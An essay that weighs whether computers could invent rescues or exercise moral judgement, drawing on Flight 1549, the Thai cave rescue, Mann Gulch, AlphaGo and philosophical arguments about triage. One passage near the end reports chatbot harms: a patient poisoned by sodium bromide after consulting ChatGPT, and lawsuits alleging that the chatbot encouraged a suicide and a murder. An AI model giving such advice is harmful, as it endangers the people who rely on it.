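A modern version of the objection appears in *what computers ought to do*, an essay by an amateur pilot who had discussed self-flying airliners with an airline's head of research. It argues that a computer "can only measure and calculate", and that even the best programmers cannot foresee every situation. Its main example is a successful crash landing, which demands a quick and innovative solution. The point about foresight is a good one against a program that follows a script with an entry for each kind of failure, but it is much weaker against one that works out a plan after the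 failure happens.

### US Airways Flight 1549

On 15 January 2009, an Airbus A320 with 155 people aboard hit a flock of geese soon after leaving LaGuardia Airport in New York, and both engines lost almost all their thrust. About three and a half minutes later, Captain Chesley Sullenberger landed the plane on the Hudson River. Everyone survived, although five people were seriously injured.

The crew already had written instructions for landing on water. The NTSB's official report, *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010), describes a three-page checklist for the failure of both engines, with ditching covered in the last part. But Airbus had designed the checklist for failures above 20,000 feet, and this aircraft was below 3,000. The crew completed only about a third of it and never reached the ditching instructions. Their training had not prepared them for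 this either, because they had practised losing both engines at 25,000 feet, in exercises where at least one engine always restarted.

Sullenberger mostly changed the order of the steps. Straight after the engines failed, he started the auxiliary power unit, a small extra engine that generates electricity. This step came much later in the checklist, at a point the crew never reached. Starting the unit kept the electrical power on, which kept the automatic protection against stalling working. The NTSB considered this critical, and a crew that followed the checklist in order would not have done it.

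He calculated very little. He judged by eye that LaGuardia was out of reach and that the other nearby airport, Teterboro, was "too far away". One minute after the bird strike, he told air traffic control that they might end up in the river. He later said that turning back would have been an "irrevocable choice" because if he fell short, he would have had nowhere else to land. He also relied on experience to choose how far to extend the flaps, and the investigators found his choice reasonable.

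The measuring and calculating went less well. Sullenberger believed he had held the right gliding speed, but the flight recorder showed that he was too slow for most of the descent. In the last 200 feet he was 15 to 19 knots below the lowest speed that leaves a proper margin above a stall. The low speed contributed to a hard touchdown and fuselage damage. The NTSB attributed it partly to stress and workload, which do not affect an autopilot.

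The investigators also asked pilots in a simulator to try returning to an airport. They ran 20 attempts with an immediate turn and discarded five because of bad data or malfunctions.

| Attempt | Successful landings |
|---|---|
| Immediate turn to LaGuardia, runway 13 | 5 of 7 |
| Immediate turn to LaGuardia, runway 22 | 2 of 6 |
| Immediate turn to Teterboro, runway 19 | 1 of 2 |
| LaGuardia, runway 13, after a 35-second delay | 0 of 1 |

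MPR News' *A final look at Flight 1549* (2010) concluded from the tests that Sullenberger could have made it back safely. Airbus agreed that a return was technically feasible but thought the pilots had made the right decision. The tests support only the conclusion that a pilot who turned back at once, without finding out what was wrong, would have reached a runway about half the time. The 35 seconds represent the time a real crew needs to understand the failure and decide what to do.

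One failed run is weak evidence that the delay mattered, because nearly half of the immediate turns also failed. But the arithmetic supports it, since an A320 without engines loses about 930 feet in 35 seconds at the checklist's average descent rate of 1,600 feet a minute. That was roughly a third of this aircraft's height, and it was also flying away from the airport.

This complicates the use of Flight 1549 as an example of what computers can't do. A program that recognised the loss of thrust within a second and compared the possible glides might have acted soon enough to reach a runway, when the human crew's only option was the river. But it would still have had to determine that the engines would not restart. The first officer spent 30 to 40 seconds trying to restart them because he didn't know how badly they were damaged.

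### The Thai cave rescue

The rescuers at Tham Luang cave in northern Thailand had days rather than seconds to act, but they needed a much stranger plan. Twelve boys aged 11 to 16 and their 25-year-old football coach entered the cave on 23 June 2018, and flooding trapped them about 2.5 kilometres from the entrance. Two British cave divers found them alive after nine days. More than a kilometre of the route out was under water, and getting through it would take seven separate dives with almost no visibility.

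The obvious options were pumping, drilling and waiting. The pumps were not lowering the water. The Thai government wanted a plan with no risk, so it had hoped to drill a shaft or wait for the monsoon to end, according to ABC7's *New Thai cave rescue details*. But nobody had a map accurate enough to drill down to the right spot. According to Irwin (2022), in *The Thailand Cave Rescue*, waiting would have meant at least four or five months on a muddy slope, and one unconfirmed reading put the oxygen in the air at 15% instead of the normal 21%.

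Rick Stanton, one of the divers who had found the boys, thought of sedating them and having divers carry them out. He telephoned Richard Harris, an Australian anaesthetist and cave diver, to ask whether he would do it. In the Association of Anaesthetists' interview *Richard Harris*, Harris recalls that he answered "Absolutely not!" and could not think of a more certain way to kill them. He agreed only after a night of meetings in which the rescuers ruled out the alternatives one by one, and after diving in to see the boys himself. They had discussed teaching the boys to dive, and restraining them so that they couldn't endanger the divers if they panicked.

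Irwin points out that Harris gave the boys a full general anaesthetic, although many accounts say they were only sedated. He did so because a sedated boy might have half woken, panicked and knocked off his mask. No one had ever taken an anaesthetised patient under water like this. The closest thing to a precedent came from a colleague of Harris's who had anaesthetised seals near Antarctica. One seal had got away before the ketamine took full effect, and the colleague later saw it swimming with its nose above the water.

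Harris calculated the doses, then deliberately made them less accurate. He settled on 5 milligrams of ketamine per kilogram at the start and 2.5 for each top-up. The divers would have to give the top-ups themselves, and they had only practised by injecting a water bottle. Harris thought approximate doses were safer than asking frightened people to do sums in the dark, so he treated everyone as weighing either 40 or 50 kilograms and labelled the bags for a small or a big child. A small bag held 100 milligrams, or about 3.4 per kilogram for the lightest boy, who weighed 29 kilograms. A big bag held 125 milligrams, or about 1.9 per kilogram for someone who weighed 65 kilograms.

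Much of the rest came from experience. Harris had given many ketamine anaesthetics while working in Vanuatu, and his diving partner Craig Challen was a vet who knew the drug. The British divers first wanted to bring out six boys in a chain. Harris objected that a problem in a narrow passage would hold up everyone behind it, so each boy travelled separately with his own diver. The team also tested the masks on local boys in a swimming pool, but this couldn't show what would happen to someone unconscious.

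Challen writes in the NZ Herald that everyone involved in the plan expected at least some of the children to die. Major Charles Hodges of the US Air Force told the Thai governor that they could probably save 60% to 70% of the boys, and that he expected three to five deaths, according to Good Morning America. A colleague recalled in *Expecting Casualties* (2018) that they had told Thai leaders plainly to expect casualties, since nobody had done anything like it before. Harris thought all the boys would most likely die, and he told an interviewer for Avant's *Staying strong to beat the odds* that he "didn't give this plan any chance of success at all".

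All twelve boys and the coach came out alive. If each boy had an independent 60% to 70% chance of survival, the probability that all twelve would survive was between about 0.2% and 1.4%. Probably the estimates were too low, or the boys' chances were closely linked, because a mask and a drug that work for one boy will probably work for the next. It is also possible, though less likely, that the rescuers were extraordinarily lucky. In any case, the people who invented the plan had little idea how good it was. They had no similar cases to learn from, and a computer would have had none either.

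Two of the rescuers died. Saman Kunan, a former Thai navy diver who had volunteered, died on 6 July on his way back from placing oxygen canisters in the cave, as GBH (2018) reported. Beirut Pakbara, another Thai navy diver, contracted a blood infection during the rescue and died of it in December 2019, according to the Taipei Times (2019).

### The escape fire at Mann Gulch

Wagner Dodge had less than a minute to come up with a plan. On 5 August 1949, he was leading a crew of smokejumpers, firefighters who arrive by parachute, in Mann Gulch, a steep valley in Montana. Fire cut them off from the river they were heading for, so they turned round and hurried uphill through thinning trees and dry grass. In *Mann Gulch Fire*, the fire scientist Rothermel (1993) reconstructed the chase from survivors' testimony, a stopped watch and mathematical models of how fire spreads.

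| Part of the retreat | Crew's speed (feet per minute) | Fire's speed (feet per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Before dropping their heavy tools | 170 | 170 to 280 |
| After dropping them | 360 | 360 to 610 |
| After Dodge stopped | About 400 | 600 to 750 |

The crew kept speeding up, but the fire still gained on them. When it was about 50 yards behind, Dodge stopped and lit the grass in front of him with a match. His fire burned off a patch of hillside, and he lay down in the ashes, where there was nothing left for the main fire to burn. He called to the others to join him. Someone reportedly shouted, "To hell with that, I'm getting out of here!" and none of the crew joined him.

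Of the 16 men the fire caught, 13 died. Two others survived by scrambling up to the ridge and through a gap in the rock. A first-person account on Wildfire Today, evidently Dodge's own statement, describes gusts of hot air that almost lifted him off the ground. When he stood up afterwards, his clothes were not scorched.

According to an online reference article also called *Mann Gulch Fire*, Dodge told the Forest Service's review board that he had never heard of anyone lighting such a fire and that it had just seemed "logical". People on the Great Plains had escaped grass fires this way long before, so in Boden's terms the idea was new to him but not new in history.

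Dodge could see, without doing any arithmetic, that the fire was catching up with the crew, and he knew that fire needs fuel. Rothermel calculated the race between the crew and the fire 44 years later and warned that his figures were estimates. He also thought that luck may have helped, because the rising smoke from the main fire could have blocked the wind for a moment. That would explain how a paper match stayed alight and why Dodge's fire crept uphill instead of racing along the valley. Dodge's idea probably worked only because the men had reached grass, which burns out quickly.

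Rothermel compares this with a 1985 fire in Idaho that trapped 73 firefighters. That fire lasted much longer, but they took refuge under reflective shelters in areas larger than football fields that crews had cleared beforehand. All of them survived, and investigators estimated that at least 60 would otherwise have died. Because the ground was already cleared, nobody had to come up with the idea when flames were 50 yards away. To prepare pilots in the same way, the NTSB recommended that manufacturers write a checklist for losing both engines at low altitude.

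### What experts recognise

People often credit intuition for rescues like these. The psychologist Gary Klein gave a more exact account of it after interviewing fire commanders about difficult decisions. He found that they rarely compared options. An experienced commander recognises a familiar type of situation, and one workable action comes to mind. He imagines carrying it out and adjusts the plan if he sees a problem. If he can't fix the problem, he moves on to another action. Klein called this recognition-primed decision-making.

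Sullenberger's account fits this well. He realised within a minute that he was too low and too slow for an airport, considered a few places to land and settled on the only one that looked long, wide and smooth enough.

Harris fits it badly. His expert recognition worked as it should, because in every case he had learned from, an unconscious patient under water with an unprotected airway was about to die. The plan that saved the boys came from slow discussion and ruling out everything else, and Harris had to act against his intuition to carry it out. Dodge falls in between. He recognised the danger faster than his crew, but he had no experience of a solution, so he worked one out from how fire behaves.

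Recognition is therefore different from invention, and can hinder it. Computers don't obviously lack recognition, since a program that has learned from many examples to suggest a few promising actions, and then looks ahead to where each one leads, does something quite close to what Klein described. Inventing as Dodge did, by reasoning from a general fact about the world to an action nobody has suggested, is a harder test.

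### The rescues that people forget

These three cases are famous because the improvised plan worked. Suppose crews in 100 emergencies try something they have never rehearsed, and it works in 10. Journalists and film-makers might cover nine of the 10 successes but only nine of the 90 failures. Anyone who learned about improvisation from those 18 stories would think it worked half the time.

The same accounts include failures that get less attention. Before the divers arrived, the boys' coach tried to swim out through the flooded passage on a rope, but he ran out of breath and the boys had to pull him back. At Mann Gulch, the squad leader took his own route to the ridge, ran between the two fires and died of his burns the next day. If Dodge's match had gone out, investigators might have remembered him as the foreman who stopped to light a fire when his men needed to run.

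Even so, people should not always stick to the list. In 1998, a fire broke out aboard a Swissair flight off Nova Scotia. The crew's checklist would have taken 20 to 30 minutes to complete, and the aircraft crashed about 20 minutes after they detected the fire. But a comparison of humans with computers should include every attempt on both sides. Dodge was one foreman among many, and most people in his position would have run, as his crew did.

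People tend to overlook routine help from machines. Few people who tell the story of the Hudson landing mention the plane's automatic stall protection, which was working during the descent while the captain was flying too slowly.

### How programs generate options

A computer can find plans that its programmer never thought of. In a search program, the programmer lists small actions and the program combines them. If ten actions are possible at each step, there are a million different six-step plans. The number grows too quickly with each added step for the program to examine every plan, so it needs some way to tell which ones are promising.

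Planning programs narrow the search by recording what each action requires and what it changes. At the river in *I, Robot*, the entries might be:

- Open a car door. The rescuer must be at the car. The person inside is then free.
- Swim ashore. The person must be free, conscious and able to swim. That person is then safe.
- Carry someone ashore. The rescuer must be beside a free person. That person is then safe.

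The goal is for both the man and the girl to be safe. Suppose she can't swim and he can. The program works backwards from the goal to what each person needs: the girl needs someone to carry her, and the man only needs to be freed. So the robot should open his door, go to the girl's car, open her door and carry her ashore. Someone on the bank might have thought of this rescue, and a simple program would find it in a fraction of a second, although nobody had listed it as an option.

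The program would find the rescue only if somebody had entered the fact that a free man can swim, and if there was enough time and air for the plan to work. If its description of the world includes fire only as a danger and never as a way to clear grass, searching will not produce Dodge's plan. The program is limited by its facts rather than by a list of plans. People have limits of this kind too, as Dodge's crew showed, but they usually know far more varied facts than anyone would think to type in.

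Simulation lets a program try out plans and keep what works. Investigators of Flight 1549 saw an example with human pilots when they asked them to ditch in a simulator at a shallow angle, about half a degree below horizontal. In 11 of 12 valid runs, the aircraft came down at between 1.5 and 3.6 degrees. In the other, an Airbus test pilot reached 0.2 degrees by coming in fast, using the radar altimeter to level off a few feet above the water, and letting the aircraft slow until it settled. A program could try thousands of such variations overnight, but its results would be only as good as the simulator's model of aircraft and water, and no such model existed for a drugged child in a flooded cave.

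Language models help with the shortage of facts because they have learned from an enormous amount of text, including odd facts that no programmer would put in a rescue program. A dispatcher could describe an emergency and ask for 50 proposals. Some will sound sensible but be impossible, and something or someone else has to reject those, such as a simulator, a planning program or a person who knows the cave.

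Famous cases make it hard to test how inventive a language model is. A model that suggests anaesthetising the boys may be repeating what happened, since newspapers all over the world covered the rescue. A fair test would simulate a new emergency in detail, with a time limit and a solution that the designers had not listed. Human rescuers would have to face the same emergency, because a model's failure alone would not show whether people do any better.

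### Moves that no human would have played

Board games provide the clearest examples of machines finding what people had missed. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the champion Lee Sedol at Go, a game in which two players place stones on a grid to surround territory. A typical position allows about 250 moves and a game lasts about 150 turns, so no computer could examine every possibility. In *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, Simpson describes how the program's move 37 in the second game baffled expert commentators. A professional acting as a judge said that humans never play such a move because it is bad, but it turned out to be decisive.

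AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would have played this move. Lee said he had thought the program merely calculated probabilities, but the move changed his mind: "Surely AlphaGo is creative."

AlphaGo did calculate probabilities. It combined a search of what might follow each move with neural networks trained on human games and then on games against itself. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, learned from 4.9 million games against itself, without any human examples, and beat the original by 100 games to none. Simpson also points out that AlphaGo was built to win by any margin. It would choose a 90% chance of a narrow victory over an 89% chance of a crushing one, while people tend to judge whether they are winning by the size of their lead, which sometimes misleads them.

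AlphaGo's move 37 was outside the options good players actually considered, because they had long since ruled out moves of that kind. The rules had always allowed it, so AlphaGo added nothing to the set of legal moves. Simpson gives a similar example from simulated air combat, in which a program beat a human fighter pilot 5–0. The program often flew straight at its opponent and fired head-on, which human pilots avoid because of the risk of collision and their instructors forbid in training.

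AlphaGo refutes Lovelace's version of the claim that computers cannot invent. Its programmers told it how to learn, but they could not have told it to play move 37, because they did not know the move was good. If what AlphaGo did counts as calculating, then calculating can produce new ideas, and the objection that computers only calculate is much weaker.

### Why a rescue is harder to invent than a move

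None of this shows that a computer would have thought of Dodge's fire, because games and mathematical proofs give a machine an unusually good chance to be original.

| | A game of Go | A mathematical proof | An untested rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice beforehand | Millions of games | As many attempts as time allows | Little or none |
| Who or what shows that an idea works | The rules | A check of every step | The people who try it |
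| Cost of a bad idea | A lost game | Wasted time | Deaths |

Suppose only 2% of a program's ideas are good. If it makes 200 independent attempts at a proof and a checker rejects the bad ones, there is about a 98% chance that at least one correct proof will remain. If it proposes a rescue and the crew has time to try only one, there is a 2% chance that it will work. The program is useful for proofs because the checker can reject its bad ideas, but a rescue crew often has no way to check a plan before trying it.

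Some rescues are easier to check than others. The glide back to LaGuardia depended on height, speed and distance, which a computer can model well, so a machine's unfamiliar plan for a powerless aircraft could deserve considerable trust. At Tham Luang, the team could check that the masks fitted but not that the boys would keep breathing. Dodge had no time to test his idea, but the Forest Service could have tested it by burning some grass on any calm day before the fire. A program could propose unusual plans in advance, for people to test while nobody is in danger.

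If a computer proposes a new rescue during the emergency, somebody has to decide whether to trust the proposal. Simpson considers a military commander who receives a computer's recommendation with obvious risks and no obvious benefits. She can defend following her own judgement by pointing to accepted practice, but she may then reject the best plan available. AlphaGo avoided this problem because the person placing its stones had agreed to put them wherever it chose.

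Dodge's crew were in the commander's position. Their foreman's plan would probably have saved most of them, but it looked insane to anyone who didn't know why he was lighting a fire, and he had perhaps 15 seconds to explain it above the noise. The crews in Idaho, who were also badly frightened, stayed where their leaders told them to, but they had trained for it and knew what the cleared ground and the shelters were for. A rescue service that wants people to act on a machine's strangest suggestions would have to do some of the persuading in advance, by letting crews see such plans succeed and fail in exercises.

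## Whether moral judgement is more than making the right choice

The judgement claim would still stand if a program chose exactly as a good triage officer would.

AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* describes moral judgements as being about what is right or good "in a non-reductive sense", so "right" can't just be another name for something measurable. A person could accept the prediction "Ann has the larger survival gain" and still reject the moral judgement "We ought to help Ann first". A program that prints the moral judgement may only be restating the prediction. Several philosophers have argued, for quite different reasons, that no program could do more than this.

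### Whether lives are comparable

Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld think the robot at the river went wrong as soon as it compared two people's chances. Their argument has roughly five steps:

1. The right to life is absolute, so we may not weigh one life against another.
2. Every optimising program adds up values and trades them off.
3. An optimising program therefore cannot respect the right to life.
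4. In a genuine moral dilemma, such as owing help to two people and being able to reach only one, both obligations persist, and the rescuer is guilty whatever she does.
5. A digital computer always delivers an unambiguous result, so it cannot be a model for deliberation of this kind.

The claim that the two lives can't be compared resembles the German ban on weighing lives, but it gives Spooner less support than they suppose. If it is true, he had no better reason to put the girl's life first than the robot had to put his first. They also say that people in emergencies follow moral intuition rather than optimise, but in the ventilator surveys, most people's intuitions favoured the patient with the better chance of survival.

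The second and third steps apply only to programs that optimise. A program can instead use a partial ranking, which ranks some pairs of options and leaves the others unranked. Suppose a boat crew can reach either Ann or Bob, and the other will drown. Going straight to Ann gives her a 50% chance of survival, going to her by a slower route gives her 40%, and going to Bob gives him 50%. The program rejects a plan only if another plan is better for somebody and worse for nobody. So it rejects the slow route and leaves the other two plans unranked, without weighing Ann's life against Bob's. It can then tell the crew about the conflict or draw lots. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld call the same principle a reasonable demand when they discuss economics, so they have little reason to object to this ranking.

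*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) describes how researchers simulated hundreds of policies for distributing donated livers in the United States. Sending livers further lets sicker patients in other regions receive them, but the journey costs more and increases the risk of damage to the organ. For each policy, the researchers recorded total deaths, differences in access between regions, transport distance and how ill the recipients were. They could rule out a policy if another did better on at least one measure and no worse on the others. They left the choice among the remaining policies to policymakers.

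The fourth step is the most plausible. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld distinguish dilemmas from ordinary conflicts. If a parent has promised one daughter a trip to the cinema and then hears that the other has a high fever, the conflict is ordinary because the fever cancels the promise. A teacher who has to get her class out of a burning school while her own child is in the next room faces a dilemma, because whichever duty she meets, the other still holds.

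They don't think a person in a dilemma may decide by rolling dice, because the situation is too serious and the decision shows what kind of person she is. That seems right about the teacher, but much less convincing about a rescuer who has to choose between two strangers. The strangers would gain nothing from learning what kind of person the rescuer is, while drawing lots would at least give them equal chances.

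The fifth step is mistaken because an unambiguous result need not name a single patient. A program can print "Both duties hold and you can meet only one", which is also unambiguous.

Calling dilemmas non-computable also raises a problem. In computer science, a problem is non-computable if no program can solve every case of it, which can happen only when there are infinitely many cases. For any finite list of emergencies, some program gives a wise officer's answer to each, even if it only looks up the answers in an enormous table. If a dilemma has no right answer, a human can't find one either, so a computer's failure to find one is not a shortcoming. The human may have a sense of guilt that the computer lacks, but showing that this matters to moral judgement requires a separate argument.

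### Gödel and the Chinese Room

In *Digital Humanism and the Limits of AI*, Nida-Rümelin gives two more general reasons to think that computers don't deliberate. One draws on the logician Kurt Gödel's 1931 proof that any consistent formal system that can express enough arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Nida-Rümelin takes the theorem to show that the human mind doesn't work like an algorithm, presumably because people can see that such statements are true.

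This seems to claim more than the theorem proves. A person can be sure that the unprovable statement is true only if they are sure that the system is consistent, and people are often wrong about that. Turing made a similar reply in 1950, that nobody had proved the human intellect to be free of such limits. Nida-Rümelin also says that algorithms cannot write proofs even in first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some". But a program that works through every possible proof in order will eventually find one for any valid formula. No program can tell, for every formula, whether a proof exists, but a triage officer never has to do that.

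His other argument is the Chinese Room, which the philosopher John Searle devised in 1980. An English speaker sits in a locked room with piles of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He follows the rulebook, matching symbols by their shapes to choose which ones to pass back, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's. He still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle concludes that a computer, which also only follows rules for handling symbols, doesn't understand anything just by running a program.

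Suppose the questions passed into Searle's Chinese room are about casualties. If Searle is right, excellent triage advice could come out of the room even though the man inside has judged nobody. Many philosophers reply that the whole room understands Chinese even if the man does not. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors, and he still wouldn't understand. The dispute continues, but the answers would be the same even if Searle were right. His argument supports the claim that moral judgement is more than making the right choice, but only by separating judgement from how well the casualties are treated.

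### Morality without a complete set of rules

Another argument starts from morality rather than computers. The philosopher John McDowell argued in *Virtue and Reason* (1979) that nobody could write down everything a decent person knows about how to behave. However subtle the moral code, there would be cases where "a mechanical application of the rules would strike one as wrong". Jonathan Dancy goes further and doubts that moral judgement relies on general principles at all. In his view, a consideration that favours an action in one case may count against it in another.

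In triage, the same fact can often support opposite decisions, depending on the circumstances. A casualty who tells the crew to leave him alone usually gives them a reason to move on, but if lack of oxygen has confused him, the same words are a reason to stay. Someone could add an exception for confused patients, but a confused patient might have made the same request in writing the week before, when he was lucid.

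Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser used this view against autonomous weapons in 2015. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015) sets out their argument, which would apply equally to a triage program:

1. A machine can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement is codifiable, meaning that someone could reduce it to an exhaustive list of principles.
2. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
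3. Therefore a machine cannot exercise moral judgement.

Philosophical Disquisitions objects to the first premise. Programmers can train a machine on many cases without stating any moral principles. In theory, they could also copy a human brain in software. The point about learning is easier to see now than in 2015, because nobody wrote a rule telling today's language models what to do about a confused patient who wants to be left alone.

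McDowell's argument is about principles that a person could write down and apply mechanically. It gives no reason to think that a network with billions of learned numbers couldn't respond to cases as a decent person would, so the first premise is false if "codifiable" has this narrow meaning. A trained network is codifiable in a broader sense, because it consists of numbers and instructions for combining them. But if the word covers every physical process that takes in a situation and produces a response, a brain might be codifiable too, and the second premise would need far more support than anyone has given it.

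This reply doesn't show that learned systems judge well. In the experiment with emergency records, labelling a patient a frequent visitor reversed some models' choices, and no decent person would have written a rule that did this. A learned system can also go wrong when familiar considerations combine in an unfamiliar way, as McDowell expects any written code to do. Hospitals would have to measure how often this happens, both with these systems and with their own staff.

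### Acting for the right reasons

A machine without moral judgement might still make fewer mistakes than a person who has it. Philosophical Disquisitions imagines a soldier who knows when attacking someone would be wrong, but who is slow and misreads the battlefield, so he attacks the wrong target 20% of the time. It also imagines a machine that doesn't respond to moral reasons but attacks the wrong target only 5% of the time. Choosing the soldier over the machine would be hard to justify to the people wrongly attacked in the additional 15% of cases.

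Purves, Jenkins and Strawser concede that this objection has some force. Their main answer is that making the right choices isn't enough. *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, a short reply to them, summarises their position as the view that deploying such machines would be wrong even if their moral decisions were as good as ours, because they cannot act for the right reasons. They support this with the example of a soldier who hates an ethnic group and joins the army to kill its members. He attacks only legitimate targets, but most of us would still object to sending him.

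We can try the same test on a paramedic who treats patients in the right order, but only because he wants a medal. People would hesitate to employ him, mostly because he might behave differently when nobody was watching. If we knew that he never would, much of the objection would disappear, though he might still seem to be using his patients.

A program is more like a medic who is indifferent to his patients than one who acts out of hatred or a desire for medals. Medicine already relies on devices that have no concern for patients. A fully automatic defibrillator, for example, analyses a patient's heart rhythm and determines whether to give a shock. People don't generally think the device's lack of concern wrongs the patient.

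The comparison isn't perfect, because a defibrillator never passes over one patient to help another. A patient who has to wait may feel entitled to a reason, and a reason that nobody holds seems like a poor one. But if a hospital's doctors choose a program because it helps those who can gain most, that is their reason for making her wait, just as it would be if they had given a nurse written instructions. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser also allow that their objection can be outweighed, for example if machines made far fewer mistakes, so it falls well short of a prohibition.

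### Options that are on a par

Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, argues that two options can be comparable even though neither is better and they are not equally good. She calls such options "on a par". In one of her examples, a patient has to choose between a week of severe pain and a year of moderate headache. Suppose neither seems worse to him. If they were exactly equal, making the headache a few days shorter would make him prefer it, so if he still has no preference, they weren't equal.

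Chang doesn't think ignorance explains this, because the patient is the authority on what hurts more and already knows what he needs to know. She also doesn't think the reason is that headaches and severe pain have no common unit. We can often rank things without one, such as when we prefer a lifetime's achievement to a slice of apple pie.

The argument against computers is that they can't make hard choices as people do. A program that gives every option a single score must rank one of two options higher or treat them as equal, so it can't represent options that are on a par, meaning that neither is better but they aren't equal either. People can choose between such options by committing themselves to one, but on this argument a machine can't commit itself.

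A partial ranking doesn't fully solve the problem with scores, because the rule that ranked the rescue plans leaves too many options unranked. Wang gives the example of choosing between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. Neither option is better in every respect, so the rule can't rank them, even though nobody would find the choice hard.

Wang proposes giving the program several scoring rules with slightly different weights, all of them morally permissible. The program ranks one option above another only if every rule does. If the rankings differ, it reports a hard choice.

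Suppose two patients need a ventilator and will die without it. Patient B has a 40% chance of surviving with it and would then live 30 years. Patient A would live 10 years. Under both rules, each patient's score is the chance of survival multiplied by (1 + the value of the years gained). Each year of life counts as 0.02 of a life saved under one rule and 0.05 under the other.

| A's chance of survival | With a year worth 0.02 | With a year worth 0.05 | Program's report |
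|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | A, by 0.72 to 0.64 | B, by 1.00 to 0.90 | Hard choice |
| 62% | A, by 0.74 to 0.64 | B, by 1.00 to 0.93 | Hard choice |
| 70% | A, by 0.84 to 0.64 | A, by 1.05 to 1.00 | Choose A |

Raising A's chance from 60% to 62% doesn't settle the choice, which is the result Chang's test requires, but a larger improvement does. If the two patients were alike in every respect, both rules would produce a tie, so the program could also distinguish a tie from a hard choice.

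Wang has not built this and expects it to be slower and more expensive than a single score. People would still have to decide which weights are permissible. Wang also thinks a system that weighs its own objectives is different in an important way from a language model that has merely learned to call some choices hard. But the proposal shows that a program's inability to recognise a hard choice comes from how people build it.

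### Whether a triage officer should commit

Chang told the student newspaper Cherwell (2026) that committing to one of two options on a par creates a new reason for choosing it. For example, someone torn between philosophy and law who commits to philosophy then has more reason to be a philosopher. She says that no machine, however sophisticated, can do this for us.

This account is strange when applied to triage, though it is attractive for choices of career or spouse. Suppose a triage officer finds two patients on a par and commits herself to one of them, which gives her a reason to treat him first. The other patient could fairly ask why her commitment should count against him. It would be like favouring a member of her own unit, except that she would have created the connection on the spot. A good officer might well avoid using this power.

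The *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI reports that Chang thinks many people drift into relationships without committing to them. An exhausted officer who treats whichever of two patients is nearer is probably drifting too. If her choice still counts as a human decision, then human decisions don't require commitment.

Tossing a coin is the obvious alternative. In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang says that a coin toss is never "intrinsically" permissible in a hard choice, meaning that the relation between the options doesn't justify it. She allows that other reasons, such as saving time, might justify it. In an emergency, saving time may be the most important reason, and fairness to the two patients is another.

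Chang recommends that machines recognise hard choices and put them to people. She is leading a project at Oxford to design such systems, with a British government-backed AI safety grant, according to *The Parity Model*, from the university's Faculty of Law. Wang points out that this won't always work, since a self-driving car that handed every hard choice to its passenger would be useless and dangerous. A triage program has the same problem if each question takes a minute and there are forty casualties.

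The program could also change its own priorities until it prefers one option. Wang counts that as resolving a hard choice rather than just picking, and says no known technology can do it as people do. It would also be risky, because the program's priorities might drift away from ours. A hospital could avoid both problems by settling the hard choices in advance. Before anyone knows which patients will benefit, its doctors and the public could commit to a policy on how much future years of life count, and the program could apply it in an emergency.

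### Knowledge that comes from living among people

DeVita, in *Can Artificial Intelligence Make High-Stakes Decisions?*, puts the missing ingredient in a person's past. His example, "Overwhelmed ER", is a pile-up on the road that sends more casualties to a hospital than its staff can treat. The doctors have to assess them quickly and decide whom to treat first. DeVita argues that:

1. Decisions like these have a factual side, such as diagnoses and test results, and a moral side, which concerns how to treat people and what we owe them.
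2. A doctor has to combine the two, and to keep revising the result as patients get worse and new ones arrive.
3. Combining them takes "relational moral knowledge", which people acquire by living with others and learning how their conduct affects them.
4. Machines can't have those experiences, so they can't make such decisions.

The first two steps fairly describe a bad night in a hospital, but they don't count against computers on their own. Constant revision tires people, while a program can easily recalculate every patient's priority whenever a monitor reports a change. DeVita believes the mixture of facts and values is too complex to compute, but his evidence is mostly that he can't see how anyone would represent it. He also gives the doctors in his example the aim of saving the most lives, which is the objective function critics usually accuse computers of having.

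The third step contains an insight. An injured woman who says "See to him first" may be brave, frightened of the treatment, or too polite to admit that she can't breathe. A nurse who has spent years with frightened people will often know which, but would struggle to explain how.

But the way people acquire a piece of knowledge may not be the only way. A trainee can learn from an older colleague's stories that polite patients understate their pain, before he has met any. Language models learn from a vast number of such stories, written by people who have lived among other people. This second-hand experience may leave out a great deal, such as tone of voice and what it feels like to be wrong about someone. Whether it leaves out too much depends on how the models are trained. To test this, researchers could record real patients, ask nurses and models which ones are understating their symptoms,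 and compare the answers with what later happened to the patients.

DeVita also points to cases where chatbots did harm. One patient was poisoned by sodium bromide he took after consulting ChatGPT, and lawsuits accuse the chatbot of encouraging a suicide and a murder. DeVita concludes that artificial agents are incapable of responding to what matters morally when the stakes are high. If the accounts are accurate, these were terrible failures and a good reason for distrust. But they can't show that artificial agents are incapable of this, just as a doctor's fatal mistake doesn't show that doctors are incapable of practising medicine.

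DeVita considers the reply that a program needs no moral knowledge of its own if it has enough data on human judgements, as in Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's method. He answers that people often depart from their own rules, that most people may be wrong about what is right, and that someone must still decide how much each consideration counts. These are sound warnings about copying survey answers. But people also have to learn morality from others who may be mistaken, and DeVita accepts that triage sometimes has no "right" answer even for doctors.

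His conclusion is milder than the fourth step. He thinks we should treat these systems as highly fallible, avoid crediting them with empathy and never trust them blindly. The argument supports that advice well, but it doesn't show that a machine could never make the right decisions in his emergency room.

### Regret after the right choice

Even people who think a program could choose correctly may feel that something is missing afterwards. In *Ethical Consistency* (1965), the philosopher Bernard Williams gave the best-known account of what is missing. He compared conflicts between duties with conflicts between beliefs. Someone who discovers that two of her beliefs can't both be true drops one of them. If she can't meet both of two duties, the one she fails to meet doesn't disappear like the dropped belief, and she may reasonably regret not meeting it even if she is sure she did the right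 thing.

In one of Williams's examples, Jim, a visitor to a South American town, finds soldiers about to shoot 20 captives. Their captain offers to let the others go if Jim shoots one himself. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld use the story as a case in which Jim is guilty whatever he does. Williams thought that Jim should probably accept, but he objected that utilitarianism makes the answer look obvious.

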